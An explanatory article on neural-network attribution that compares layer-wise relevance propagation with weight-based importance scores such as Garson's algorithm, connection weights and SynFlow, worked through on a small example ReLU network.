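# Layer-wise relevance propagation and path products of weights as measures of a neuron's influence on the output

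## Neurons, weights and paths to the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network by dividing the output value among the units that produced it, one layer at a time, until each input has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the shares indicate which pixels counted for or against a label such as "cat".

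LRP is one of several attribution methods, which score inputs or internal units by their contribution to an output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) phrases the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" This question matters in practice because a classifier can do well on test images by exploiting an artefact in the photographs, which its accuracy alone will not reveal. For this reason, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) treats explanation as part of validating a model. The same question applies to a unit deep inside the network, but it is harder to answer there because the unit affects the output only through other units.

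### The network as a weighted graph

A neural network is built from neurons, or units. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87. Perhaps the most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With a ReLU, this neuron would output 0.87. If the sum had been negative, the neuron would have output zero and would count as inactive on that input.

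In a feed-forward network, the neurons form layers, and activations travel only forward, from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output layer. A classifier usually has one output neuron per class. The raw score of a class, before it is converted to a probability, is its logit. The softmax function does this conversion. In another example from Jurafsky and Martin, it converts the largest of six scores, 3.2, to a probability of 0.74. Each probability depends on the logits of all the classes, so a class can gain probability simply because a rival class's logit fell. Sarpong and Commey therefore take the logit of the class in question as the quantity to explain.

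Mathematically, all this is a graph. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, define a ReLU network as a directed graph without cycles, in which the neurons are the nodes, every connection is an edge with a weight, and each neuron beyond the inputs has a bias. A path is a chain of connected neurons, one per layer, that runs from an input or hidden neuron to an output. (Some authors, among them Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, say "walk".)

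Every path has a path product, the product of the edge weights along it. *G-SGD* (2018), a paper on training ReLU networks, uses this product as the value of the path. After training, the product is the same for every input, but the input determines which paths are active. In a ReLU network, a path is active if every neuron along it is active. A single inactive neuron prevents the path from transmitting anything from its start to the output, however large its weights. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) accordingly gives each path an activity of 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not.

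### The example network

A network with two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases is enough to show most of what follows. Its formulas are:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2)
- h3 = ReLU(−x1 + x2)
- y = 3·h1 + h2 + 5·h3

Let the inputs be x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. Then h1 = 1 and h2 = 4. The weighted sum at h3 is −1, so the ReLU sets h3 to 0. The output is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.

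Each of the two inputs can reach the output through any of the three hidden neurons, which makes six paths.

| Path | Weights along it | Path product | On this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → y | 1, 3 | 3 | active |
| x2 → h1 → y | −1, 3 | −3 | active |
| x1 → h2 → y | 1, 1 | 1 | active |
| x2 → h2 → y | 2, 1 | 2 | active |
| x1 → h3 → y | −1, 5 | −5 | off |
| x2 → h3 → y | 1, 5 | 5 | off |

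The two paths through h3 contribute nothing to the output on this input, even though their products have the largest absolute values in the table. Ranking the hidden neurons by their weights alone would still put h3 first.

### Sensitivity, contribution and the effect of removal

The influence of x1 on the output of 7 can be defined in at least three ways, which give three different values.

One reading is sensitivity, meaning how the output responds to a small change. If x1 rises from 2 to 2.1, the output rises from 7 to 7.4, a rate of 4 per unit. This rate is the derivative of the output with respect to x1, and it holds only for changes too small to turn any neuron on or off.

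Influence can also mean contribution, which is what LRP computes: the share of the output that came from a particular input or neuron. While h1 and h2 are active and h3 is not, the formulas simplify to y = 3(x1 − x2) + (x1 + 2·x2) = 4·x1 − x2. For the inputs x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, x1 contributes 8 and x2 contributes −1, which add up to the output of 7. A contribution can exceed the total, as here, when another is negative. The output can also be divided among the hidden neurons, with 3 from h1, 4 from h2 and 0 from h3.

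The remaining reading is how much the output changes when we set x1 to zero and run the network again. In this case, the output stays at 7. The activation of h1 falls to 0 and that of h2 to 2, but the weighted sum at h3 is now 1, so h3 activates and adds 5 to the output.

| Part | Sensitivity | Contribution | Fall in output when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| x2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
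| h1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| h3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

For the hidden neurons, contribution and removal effect match because these neurons feed the output through a plain weighted sum, and no later neuron can turn on or off in response. The two can differ when a non-linear step lies in between, as they do for x1. The sensitivity of 5 in the row for h3 refers to changing h3's activation directly. A tiny change to either input would not alter that activation, because the weighted sum at h3 is well below zero.

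The difference between sensitivity and contribution was a main argument for LRP in its early years. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a linear classifier, whose output is a sum of pixel values times weights. Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by its squared or absolute weight, regardless of the pixel's value. A decomposition uses the weight times the value, so a feature counts only if it is present in the image. In the paper's photograph of a scooter, sensitivity scores are high on stretches of empty street, because motorbike-like shapes placed there would raise the scooter score, while LRP scores highlight parts of the scooter. Montavon and colleagues draw the same distinction for a picture of a car: sensitivity analysis identifies changes that would raise or lower the car score,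 but does not explain why the network saw a car in the first place.

In a trained network, the gap between sensitivity and contribution scores can be very wide. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion that weather researchers use as a test case. The network is small, with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU neurons, but it has more than 1.5 million paths from the inputs to each output. Over 500 states of the system, sensitivity scores were almost uncorrelated with the scores from a group of contribution methods that included LRP, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02. The correlation between their absolute values was at most 0.35. Some of the disagreement over sign arises because the inputs can be negative, and multiplying a derivative by a negative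 input reverses its sign. This cannot happen with inputs that are never negative, such as raw pixel brightness, so the near-zero correlations probably overstate the gap in image models.

The measured effect of removing a value can depend on what replaces it. Researchers often use zero, but they also use the average over a dataset or the value from an unrelated input. In the example network, the output falls from 7 to 3 as x1 falls from 2 to 1. Below 1, h3 becomes active and the output rises again, returning to 7 when x1 reaches zero. Replacing x1 with 1, which might be its average, therefore gives a drop of 4, while replacing it with zero gives no drop.

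Something similar happens in language models, and researchers call it self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an illustration with an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. Suppose the head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct next token, and the logit drops by only 0.2 when the head is ablated. Changes in later components have then made up the other 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) draws the corresponding distinction between a direct effect, which leaves out whatever happens in later components, and a total effect, which lets the disturbance run on through the network. Ablation measures the total effect. (A direct effect is also narrower than a contribution in the sense used here, because a contribution includes what reaches the output through intermediate neurons.)

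Researchers are still studying why the later components respond to ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four language models judge statements true or false, and found in each model one or two neurons responsible for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal in those neurons gradually instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those moved against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these 52 also oppose the signal in the intact model, so ablation lifts opposition that was already there. They chose the 81 for their links to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere. The neuron h3 instead stays inactive until x1 drops below 1 and then rises as x1 falls further, but a single ablation is not enough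 to distinguish this pattern from a proportional response.

A contribution of 8 for x1 is still valid, but it should not be read as a prediction of the output without x1. Sarpong and Commey warn against this confusion because most attribution scores compare a prediction with some reference, and they equal the effect of an intervention only under assumptions that papers rarely state. The choice of reference also changes the contributions in this example. The contributions 8 and −1 explain the difference from an output of 0, which the network gives when both inputs are zero. If the reference is instead x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, where the output is 3, the difference to explain is 4, and all of it is attributed to x1.

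### One input or the whole network

Every number so far, apart from the weights and path products, is specific to the input x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. Such scores are usually called local, while a global score describes a model's behaviour across a dataset. Higgs and colleagues also use these terms.

Local scores can change completely from one input to the next. With x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 the output is again 7, but now h3 contributes 5 of it and h1 contributes nothing. A global score for h3 has to combine such cases, so it depends on which inputs are included and how often each kind occurs. It also depends on how the calculation treats signs. The sensitivity of the output to x1 is 4 at the first input and −4 at the second. The average of these values is zero, which makes x1 look irrelevant, while the average of their absolute values is 4.

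In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* introduced an early global score. It defined the "relevance" of a unit as the increase in the network's error, over the whole training set, when that unit is removed. In LRP, by contrast, relevance is a share of one output. One of their test networks had four on/off inputs, A to D, and had to turn its output on if A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. After training, one hidden unit handled the first case (the rule) and another handled the second (the exception). Averaged over 100 trained networks, the estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. This ranking is sensible for trimming networks, which was Mozer and Smolensky's aim, because without the exception unit the network still gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right. But a score of 0.17 doesn't show that the exception unit is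 the one that turns the output on when all four inputs are off.

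## Influence computed from the weights alone

Mozer and Smolensky's score depends on a training set, but other global scores can be computed from the trained weights alone. They multiply the weights along the paths from a neuron to the output, so the neuron's score is the same whatever input the network receives.

### Garson's algorithm and connection weights

The best known of these scores is Garson's algorithm, which G. David Garson published in 1991 and A. T. C. Goh modified in 1995. It applies to networks with one hidden layer. The method first divides each hidden neuron among the inputs, in proportion to the absolute values of the incoming weights, and then multiplies each share by the absolute value of the neuron's outgoing weight. With wᵢⱼ for the weight from input i to hidden neuron j, and vⱼ for the weight from that neuron to the output, the score of input i is

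Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|

where k runs over all the inputs. Dividing each score by the total turns the scores into percentages.

In the example network, h1 has incoming weights of 1 and −1, so each input gets half of it. Each input also gets half of h3, while x1 gets a third of h2 and x2 gets two thirds. After multiplication by the outgoing weights (3, 1 and 5), x1 has 1.5 + 0.33 + 2.5 = 4.33 out of a total of 9, or 48%, and x2 has the other 52%. If a program multiplies by the outgoing weight before normalising within each hidden neuron, the outgoing weight cancels, and the result is 44% for x1 and 56% for x2.

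Garson's percentages have no sign, so they cannot show whether an input raises or lowers the output (*Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, manual page of the NeuralNetTools software package). They also change if the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron double and its outgoing weight halves, even though the network still computes the same function.

Olden and Jackson (2002) kept the signs. Their connection-weight method multiplies the raw weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products:

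Cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ

For x1 the sum is 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, and for x2 it is −3 + 2 + 5 = 4. Paths with opposite signs now cancel, which NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights* lists as an advantage over Garson's algorithm. The method also extends to several hidden layers, where the sum over paths becomes a product of weight matrices. (Similar products in language models go by the name of virtual weights.)

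If the hidden neurons had no ReLU, the network would compute y = −x1 + 4·x2, and the connection weights scores of −1 and 4 would be its exact slopes. With the ReLUs, h1 and h3 can never be active together, because one's weighted sum is x1 − x2 and the other's is x2 − x1. The scores therefore add up paths that no input activates at the same time. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the actual sensitivities are 4 and −1, so both scores have the wrong sign.

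### Tests on simulated and real data

A 2003 comparison of eight methods used a real ecological dataset in which the true importance of the variables was unknown, so it could not establish which method was right. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) therefore used simulated data with known numerical relationships and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Connection weights were also the only method that consistently ranked all the variables correctly. Garson's algorithm, which ecologists used most, did worst.

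Simulating data with known relationships makes it possible to measure a method's accuracy, but only for the kind of relationship simulated. Connection weights are exact for a linear network, so they should do well wherever a trained network is close to linear, but this is little evidence of how well they do on curved relationships. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, criticised the design of most earlier comparisons and, contrary to the earlier result, found Garson's algorithm preferable to connection weights in a later simulation.

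A doctoral thesis that reused Fischer's formulas helps explain some of the disagreement. Da Costa (2021), in *Uso e estabilidade de seletores de variáveis baseados nos pesos de conexão*, generated three random inputs, a, b and c, and trained 500 networks on each of several targets. When the target was a + 0.5b + 0.1c, both methods ranked the inputs correctly in all 500 networks. When a² replaced a, Garson's algorithm still ranked a first in 495 networks, but connection weights ranked a first in only 187 and b first in 232. Cancellation is a likely reason. To reproduce a², a network needs some neurons that respond to high values of a and others that respond to low values. The path products through these two groups have opposite signs, like those from x1 through h1 and h3.

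The true ranking is unknown for real data, so da Costa could measure only consistency. For each input, the thesis reports the share of the 500 networks that assigned the input's most common rank. The table gives the average of these shares over the inputs of each dataset.

| Data | Inputs | Garson | Connection weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated datasets | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Haberman (survival after cancer surgery) | 3 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
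| Iris (flower species) | 4 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Wine Quality | 12 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Parkinson's (voice recordings) | 22 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

In the published version of the study, *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights*, Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa (2021) conclude that the rankings are considerably less stable on real data. Rankings of 22 inputs are less likely to agree than rankings of three, so the fall in the table partly reflects the number of inputs. The instability is still a problem for anyone who follows the usual practice of training one network and reporting its ranking. In da Costa's review of studies from 2015 to 2020, fewer than 7% averaged the scores over several networks. One study, on wastewater treatment, trained ten networks of the same design and got a different Garson ranking from each.

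The scores may be accurate for each network even when the rankings are unstable. Several inputs in the Parkinson's data are closely related measures of the same voice irregularities, so two networks may well rely on different ones. Each ranking could then be a fair description of its network, though it would be a poor guide to the disease.

### Absolute weights through several layers

The same idea can score a hidden neuron in a deep network. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, took their inspiration from Garson's algorithm but dropped the normalisation within each neuron. They replace every weight with its absolute value and multiply the weight matrices from the output back to the layer of interest:

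z(ℓ) = |w(y)|ᵀ · |W(L)| · … · |W(ℓ+1)|

Here w(y) holds the weights into the output, L is the last hidden layer, and W(ℓ+1) holds the weights from layer ℓ to the next. The result, which Tsang and colleagues call the aggregated weight, has one entry for each neuron in layer ℓ, equal to the sum of the absolute path products over all paths from that neuron to the output.

This sum is an upper limit on the absolute value of the neuron's gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's activation. By the chain rule, the gradient is also a sum over paths, and each term is a path product multiplied by the slopes of the activation functions along the path. A ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so setting every slope to 1 never makes a term smaller in absolute value. Replacing every weight with its absolute value then stops terms of opposite sign from cancelling. The proof works for any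 activation function whose slope stays between −1 and 1.

For the example network's inputs, the formula gives 3 + 1 + 5 = 9 for x1 and 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 for x2. The true derivatives never exceed 5 for x1 and 7 for x2 in absolute value. The limit is most useful when it is small, because a neuron with an aggregated weight close to zero can have little effect on the output per unit of activation, whatever the input. A large value does not rule out a large effect, but does not establish one either.

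Tsang and colleagues used the aggregated weight to find interactions, which are groups of inputs whose joint effect is not just the sum of their separate effects. To score a pair of inputs, they multiply the aggregated weight of each neuron in the first hidden layer by the smaller of the two absolute weights connecting the inputs to that neuron, then add up the results across the layer. They tested this on ten formulas with known interactions, using networks with four hidden layers, and measured how well the scores separated interacting pairs from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, a much slower method based on regression trees, and between 0.70 and 0.76 for three other methods.

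These are good results for a score that ignores the data, but the training method probably helped. Tsang and colleagues penalized large weights during training to suppress unimportant paths, and without that penalty a large path product may be a weaker sign that the network uses the path. The score can also be positive when there is no interaction. If the outgoing weights of h1 and h3 were 3 and −3, the two neurons together would add exactly 3(x1 − x2) to the output, which contains no interaction, yet their interaction score would be 6. Tsang and colleagues discuss such cases and consider exact cancellation highly unlikely in a trained network.

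### SynFlow and pruning without data

Individual weights can have path scores too. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) used such scores for pruning, which means removing weights to make a network smaller. Their algorithm, SynFlow, prunes before training, while the weights are still random. It scores each weight by adding up the absolute path products of all the input-to-output paths that run through it.

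The algorithm replaces every weight with its absolute value, sets every input to 1 and adds up the outputs. In a plain network without biases, this total is the sum of all the absolute path products, so there is no need to list the paths. Multiplying a weight by the derivative of the total with respect to it gives the part of the total that comes from paths through that weight. One backward pass computes this for every weight.

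In the example network the total is 3 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 5 = 19, of which 6 passes through the outgoing weight of h1, 3 through that of h2 and 10 through that of h3. The scores of the six weights in the first layer also add up to 19, and the scores of the weights entering each hidden neuron add up to the score of the weight leaving it. Tanaka and colleagues prove that this balance holds at every hidden neuron for any score that multiplies a weight by a derivative, if the activation function is a ReLU or one of a few similar functions. They cite LRP among earlier work with similar conservation properties.

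Because of conservation, pruning all at once can delete an entire layer. Every layer has the same total score, so the weights in the largest layer have the lowest scores on average, and a single cutoff can remove all of them. Nothing then passes through the network, and training cannot work. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer-collapse. SynFlow avoids it by pruning in 100 rounds and recomputing the scores each time. As a layer loses weights, the remaining weights share its total, so their scores rise relative to those in other layers.

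Tanaka and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 combinations of image classifiers and datasets. When fewer than about 3% of the weights remained, it gave higher accuracy than random pruning, pruning by weight size, and two methods that use training data, SNIP and GraSP. With milder pruning, SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better.

The experiments show that path products help keep a network with random weights trainable. They are much weaker evidence about which connections matter after training. In the example network, SynFlow would first cut the connection from x1 to h2, which has a score of 1. On the input x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, that cut lowers the output from 7 to 5. h2's two remaining connections would be the next candidates, though h2 originally contributed 4 of the 7. The connections of h3, which is inactive on this input, would survive longest.

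### Bringing the input back in

The aggregated weights (3 for h1, 1 for h2 and 5 for h3) rank the hidden neurons in the reverse order of their contributions on this input. A better formula for combining the weights would not fix this, because h3's contribution changes with the input while the weights stay the same.

Mohsen, Warrell and colleagues, in *Weight-based Neural Network Interpretability using Activation Tuning and Personalized Products* (2020), took a step towards including the data. Their Personalized Weight Product multiplies the signed weight matrices together, takes the absolute value of the result and multiplies it by the input values:

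PWP = X · |W₁ · W₂ · … · Wₙ|

X can hold a single case, such as one patient, or a group of cases. Garson's algorithm takes absolute values before combining the weights, but here paths of opposite sign can cancel first.

Mohsen and colleagues tested the method on two medical tasks. The first was predicting how patients with acute myeloid leukaemia respond to drugs, from more than 26,000 inputs. The 100 genes that the new score ranked highest had more recorded links to the disease than Garson's top 100. The second was predicting which diabetes patients would return to hospital. Two of the new score's top five features were on a list of clinically important ones drawn from the medical literature, only slightly better than Garson's one. Agreement with the literature is also indirect evidence, since a network may base its predictions on features that doctors consider unimportant.

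A third test used images of handwritten digits and networks from which Mohsen and colleagues had removed the less active neurons during training. The highlighted pixels changed with the input image, and for two images of the same digit they followed each image's own edges. Some of this would happen with any weights, because the score multiplies the weights by the image.

On the example input, the signed products of −1 and 4 have absolute values of 1 and 4, and multiplying these by the inputs gives 2 for x1 and 4 for x2. The actual contributions are 8 and −1. The input now affects the size of each score but not which paths are counted, so the products still include both paths through the inactive h3. Without those two paths, the signed sums are 4 and −1, and multiplying them by the inputs gives the actual contributions.

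## How relevance is passed back from the output

Dropping the two inactive paths gave the right contributions for the example network, but this was practical only because there were just six paths to check by hand. LRP gets the same contributions without listing paths. It works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, using the activations this input produced, so it automatically excludes inactive neurons.

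### The backward pass

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the input and store the activation of every neuron.
2. Choose an output neuron. Set its relevance to its value before the softmax, and set the relevance of all the other output neurons to zero.
3. Divide the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added to its weighted sum.
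4. Add up what each lower neuron receives. The total is that neuron's relevance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, layer by layer, down to the inputs.

Bach and colleagues call the amount that travels down a single connection a message. Let aᵢ be the activation of the lower neuron i (or the value of input i), wᵢⱼ the weight from i to the upper neuron j, and Rⱼ the relevance of j. The message from j to i is then

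Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ

where k runs over all the neurons that feed j. This is the basic rule, also known as LRP-0. The activation function does not appear in it, and affects the messages only through the activations and the relevance arriving from above. The rule therefore works even for activation functions that have no derivative.

Step 2 determines what the scores explain. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016) applies LRP to the image classifier VGG-16 and a photograph of a castle. The network scored "castle" at 11.0 and "church" at 9.5. The tutorial keeps the 11.0 and sets the other 999 class scores to zero, so the backward pass divides up the evidence for a castle. This does not explain why the network preferred "castle" to "church", because a stone wall could raise both scores equally and still receive positive relevance. The backward pass can also start from a class the network did not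 choose. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, suggest starting from the correct label when the prediction is wrong.

### Two constraints and what follows from them

Bach and colleagues define LRP by two constraints on the messages, and the basic rule is just one way to satisfy them. The first is that a neuron's relevance equals the sum of the messages it receives from above:

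Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

The second is that the messages a neuron sends down add up to its own relevance:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ

Conservation follows in two moves. Add up the second equation over all the neurons j in the upper layer, then change the order of summation and apply the first equation:

Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ

The two layers therefore have the same total relevance. The same is true of every pair of neighbouring layers, so the relevance of the inputs adds up to the output value the pass started from.

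The basic rule meets the second constraint because the fractions aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ for each neuron j add up to 1. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) write the fractions for a layer as a matrix with one column per upper neuron, and call a rule relevance-conserving if every column adds up to 1. Individual fractions can be negative or greater than 1.

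### The example network in full

On the input x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the stored activations are 1 for h1, 4 for h2 and 0 for h3, and the output is 7. The pass starts with a relevance of 7 at y. The terms of y are 1 · 3 = 3 from h1, 4 · 1 = 4 from h2 and 0 · 5 = 0 from h3. They add up to 7, so the messages are 3, 4 and 0. Neuron h3 receives no relevance despite its large weight, because the rule multiplies that weight by an activation of zero.

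Each hidden neuron then divides its relevance between the two inputs.

| Hidden neuron | Relevance | Term from x1 | Term from x2 | Sum of terms | Message to x1 | Message to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 6 | −3 |
| h2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| h3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | | | | 8 | −1 |

For h1, the term from x1 is twice the sum, so x1 receives twice h1's relevance, and x2 receives h1's relevance with its sign reversed. The columns add up to 8 for x1 and −1 for x2, for a total of 7.

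Connection weights gave the opposite signs, −1 for x1 and 4 for x2. Writing both methods as backward passes shows why. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, write connection weights as the recursion Rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼRⱼ, which is LRP without the activations and the division. Starting from 1 at the output, this recursion assigns 3, 1 and 5 to the hidden neurons. The 5 at h3 then contributes −5 to x1 and 5 to x2, which is enough to reverse both signs. The innsight package can also multiply the final scores by the input values, but the scores still include the share from h3, as they do with the Personalized Weight Product.

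### Negative relevance

A negative score marks evidence against the output being explained. Samek and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates urban scenes from all others, in which buildings and cars should have positive scores and trees negative ones. In Montavon's castle photograph, the outline of the castle has positive relevance, while a traffic sign has negative relevance. (The tutorial uses modified rules in the lower layers.)

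The sign of a message depends on the sign of the upper neuron's relevance and on whether the lower neuron's contribution has the same sign as the upper neuron's weighted sum. When the contribution and the sum have opposite signs, Bach and colleagues describe the lower neuron as firing against the overall trend. The weighted sum at h1 is positive and x2 lowers it, so h1, which has a relevance of 3, sends x2 a negative message.

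Two sign reversals along a path cancel out. If the weight from h1 to the output were −3 instead of 3, the output would be −3 + 4 = 1, and h1 would have a relevance of −3. It would pass −6 to x1 and 3 to x2, bringing their total relevance to −4 and 5. x2 would get positive relevance through h1 because it lowers the activation of a neuron that lowers the output.

### Why conservation does not settle the answer

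Many ways of dividing up an output conserve its total, and some of them make poor explanations. Bach and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear classifier, whose output f(x) is a bias plus one term tᵢ for each input. A rule could divide the output according to the absolute sizes of the terms:

Rᵢ = f(x) · |tᵢ| / Σₖ |tₖ|

The scores add up to f(x), as conservation requires. But every score has the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count against it, which Bach and colleagues consider unrealistic for many classification problems. They find it more plausible to score each input by its own term, keeping its sign, plus an equal share of the bias.

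Near the example input, the network computes 4·x1 − x2, and the two terms equal 8 and −1 at that input. The table shows the results of applying the counterexample and two other conserving rules to these terms.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Absolute sizes, in one step from output to inputs | 6.22 | 0.78 | 7 |
| Absolute sizes, layer by layer | 4 | 3 | 7 |
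| Equal shares at every neuron | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

Equal shares do not depend on the weights or the input, yet they still conserve the total. Checking the total is therefore useful for testing the software, but of little use for judging the individual scores. Bach and colleagues mention a further constraint that a rule could satisfy, which is that when a neuron's relevance and weighted sum are both positive, a larger positive term should never receive a smaller message. The other rules in the table also satisfy this constraint, because using absolute sizes keeps positive terms in order and equal shares never give the larger term less.

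In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) suggest using absolute values to divide relevance among the terms of an addition, on the grounds that each term should receive relevance in proportion to its magnitude. This avoids dividing by a sum whose terms nearly cancel, but that step no longer distinguishes terms that support the result from terms that oppose it.

Later theory still leaves the choice of LRP rule open. Deep Taylor decomposition, which LRP's developers proposed as a foundation for its rules, derives each rule by approximating a neuron's relevance around a reference point, called a root point. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) prove that the theory can justify any explanation if the root points may vary with the input to the layer. They contrast it with Shapley values, an attribution method from game theory. Shapley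 values are the only attribution that satisfies a particular set of four axioms, but no comparable result establishes a unique LRP rule.

The basic rule needs a justification other than conservation. Samek and colleagues also ask that scores reflect how the model uses a feature on the given input, and that their signs be meaningful. Dividing relevance equally fails the first test, and dividing it by absolute size fails the second. For a linear model, weight times input passes both, and the basic rule extends that calculation to each layer of a network. This is a reasonable argument for starting with the basic rule, but it does not show that sensible local divisions combine into a faithful account of a deep network. Sixt and Landgraf's proof undermines a theoretical guarantee but does not show how well any given rule performs when researchers test it by changing the input.

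### Biases and small denominators

The example network has no biases, but most real networks do. Suppose h1 has a bias of 1, so that h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1). On the same input, its activation rises to 2, the output rises to 10, and h1 receives a relevance of 6. The bias supplies half of the weighted sum at h1, so the rule must specify where to assign the corresponding half of h1's relevance.

Bach and colleagues give two versions of the formula. Their introductory version, used above, leaves the bias out of the denominator, while their version for multilayer networks includes it.

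| Denominator at h1 | x1 | x2 | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the bias (2) | 8 | −1 | 3 | 10 |
| Without the bias (1) | 14 | −4 | 0 | 10 |

With the bias in the denominator, the inputs keep the scores they had before, and the remaining 3 stays with the bias. In general, the messages from neuron j to the neurons below then add up to Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), where bⱼ is the bias and zⱼ is the weighted sum including it. A negative bias makes this total larger than Rⱼ when zⱼ is positive, so biases can add relevance as well as absorb it. Leaving the bias out preserves the total relevance over the inputs exactly but inflates their scores. Near this input the network computes 4·x1 − x2 + 3, which matches the first row of the table but not the second.

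Samek and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. Relevance is then conserved if the total includes the relevance assigned to biases, but the inputs' relevance alone may add up to noticeably more or less than the output. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) mentions that training the network with all biases set to zero avoids this problem.

Division also causes problems when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. In the network without biases, if x1 = 1.01 and x2 = 1, the terms at h1 are 1.01 and −1. Their sum is 0.01, so the fractions are 101 and −100. These fractions are large, but the activation of h1 is also only 0.01, which gives it a relevance of 0.03, so the messages are 3.03 and −3.

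Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain that this works when the ratio of a neuron's activation to its weighted sum stays bounded. The ratio is never more than 1 for a ReLU, and it is also bounded for tanh, which likewise outputs zero when its input is zero. The sigmoid function outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so the ratio grows without limit as the sum approaches zero. If h1 were a sigmoid neuron, its activation would be about 0.5 and its messages about 152 and −151. In their experiments with sigmoid and similar networks, LRP produced no meaningful attributions, even with a small stabilising number in the denominator.

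A ReLU network loses this protection if the denominator omits the bias. With a bias of 1 at h1, the activation is 1.01 but the sum of the other terms is still 0.01, and the messages jump to about 306 and −303. The formula in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) omits the bias, which may explain some of the poor results it reports. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds, the pixels the basic rule ranked highest were not very informative. The results for VGG-16 were also disappointing. Nyiri and Gibaru attribute the problem to small denominators.

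Samek and colleagues include the bias and still find that the basic rule gives noisy explanations in deep networks, so they reserve the rule for simple functions such as the topmost layers. Other rules stabilise the division or favour positive terms. A neuron with no bias and all-zero inputs would make even the basic rule divide zero by zero, so Montavon's code adds a billionth to the denominator.

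### The cost of an explanation

Montavon carries out the basic rule in four operations per layer. For the first layer of the example network they are:

1. Compute the weighted sums of the upper neurons: 1, 4 and −1.
2. Divide the relevance of each upper neuron by its sum: 3, 1 and 0.
3. Pass these numbers back through the weights: 4 for x1 and −1 for x2.
4. Multiply by the activations, here the input values: 8 and −1.

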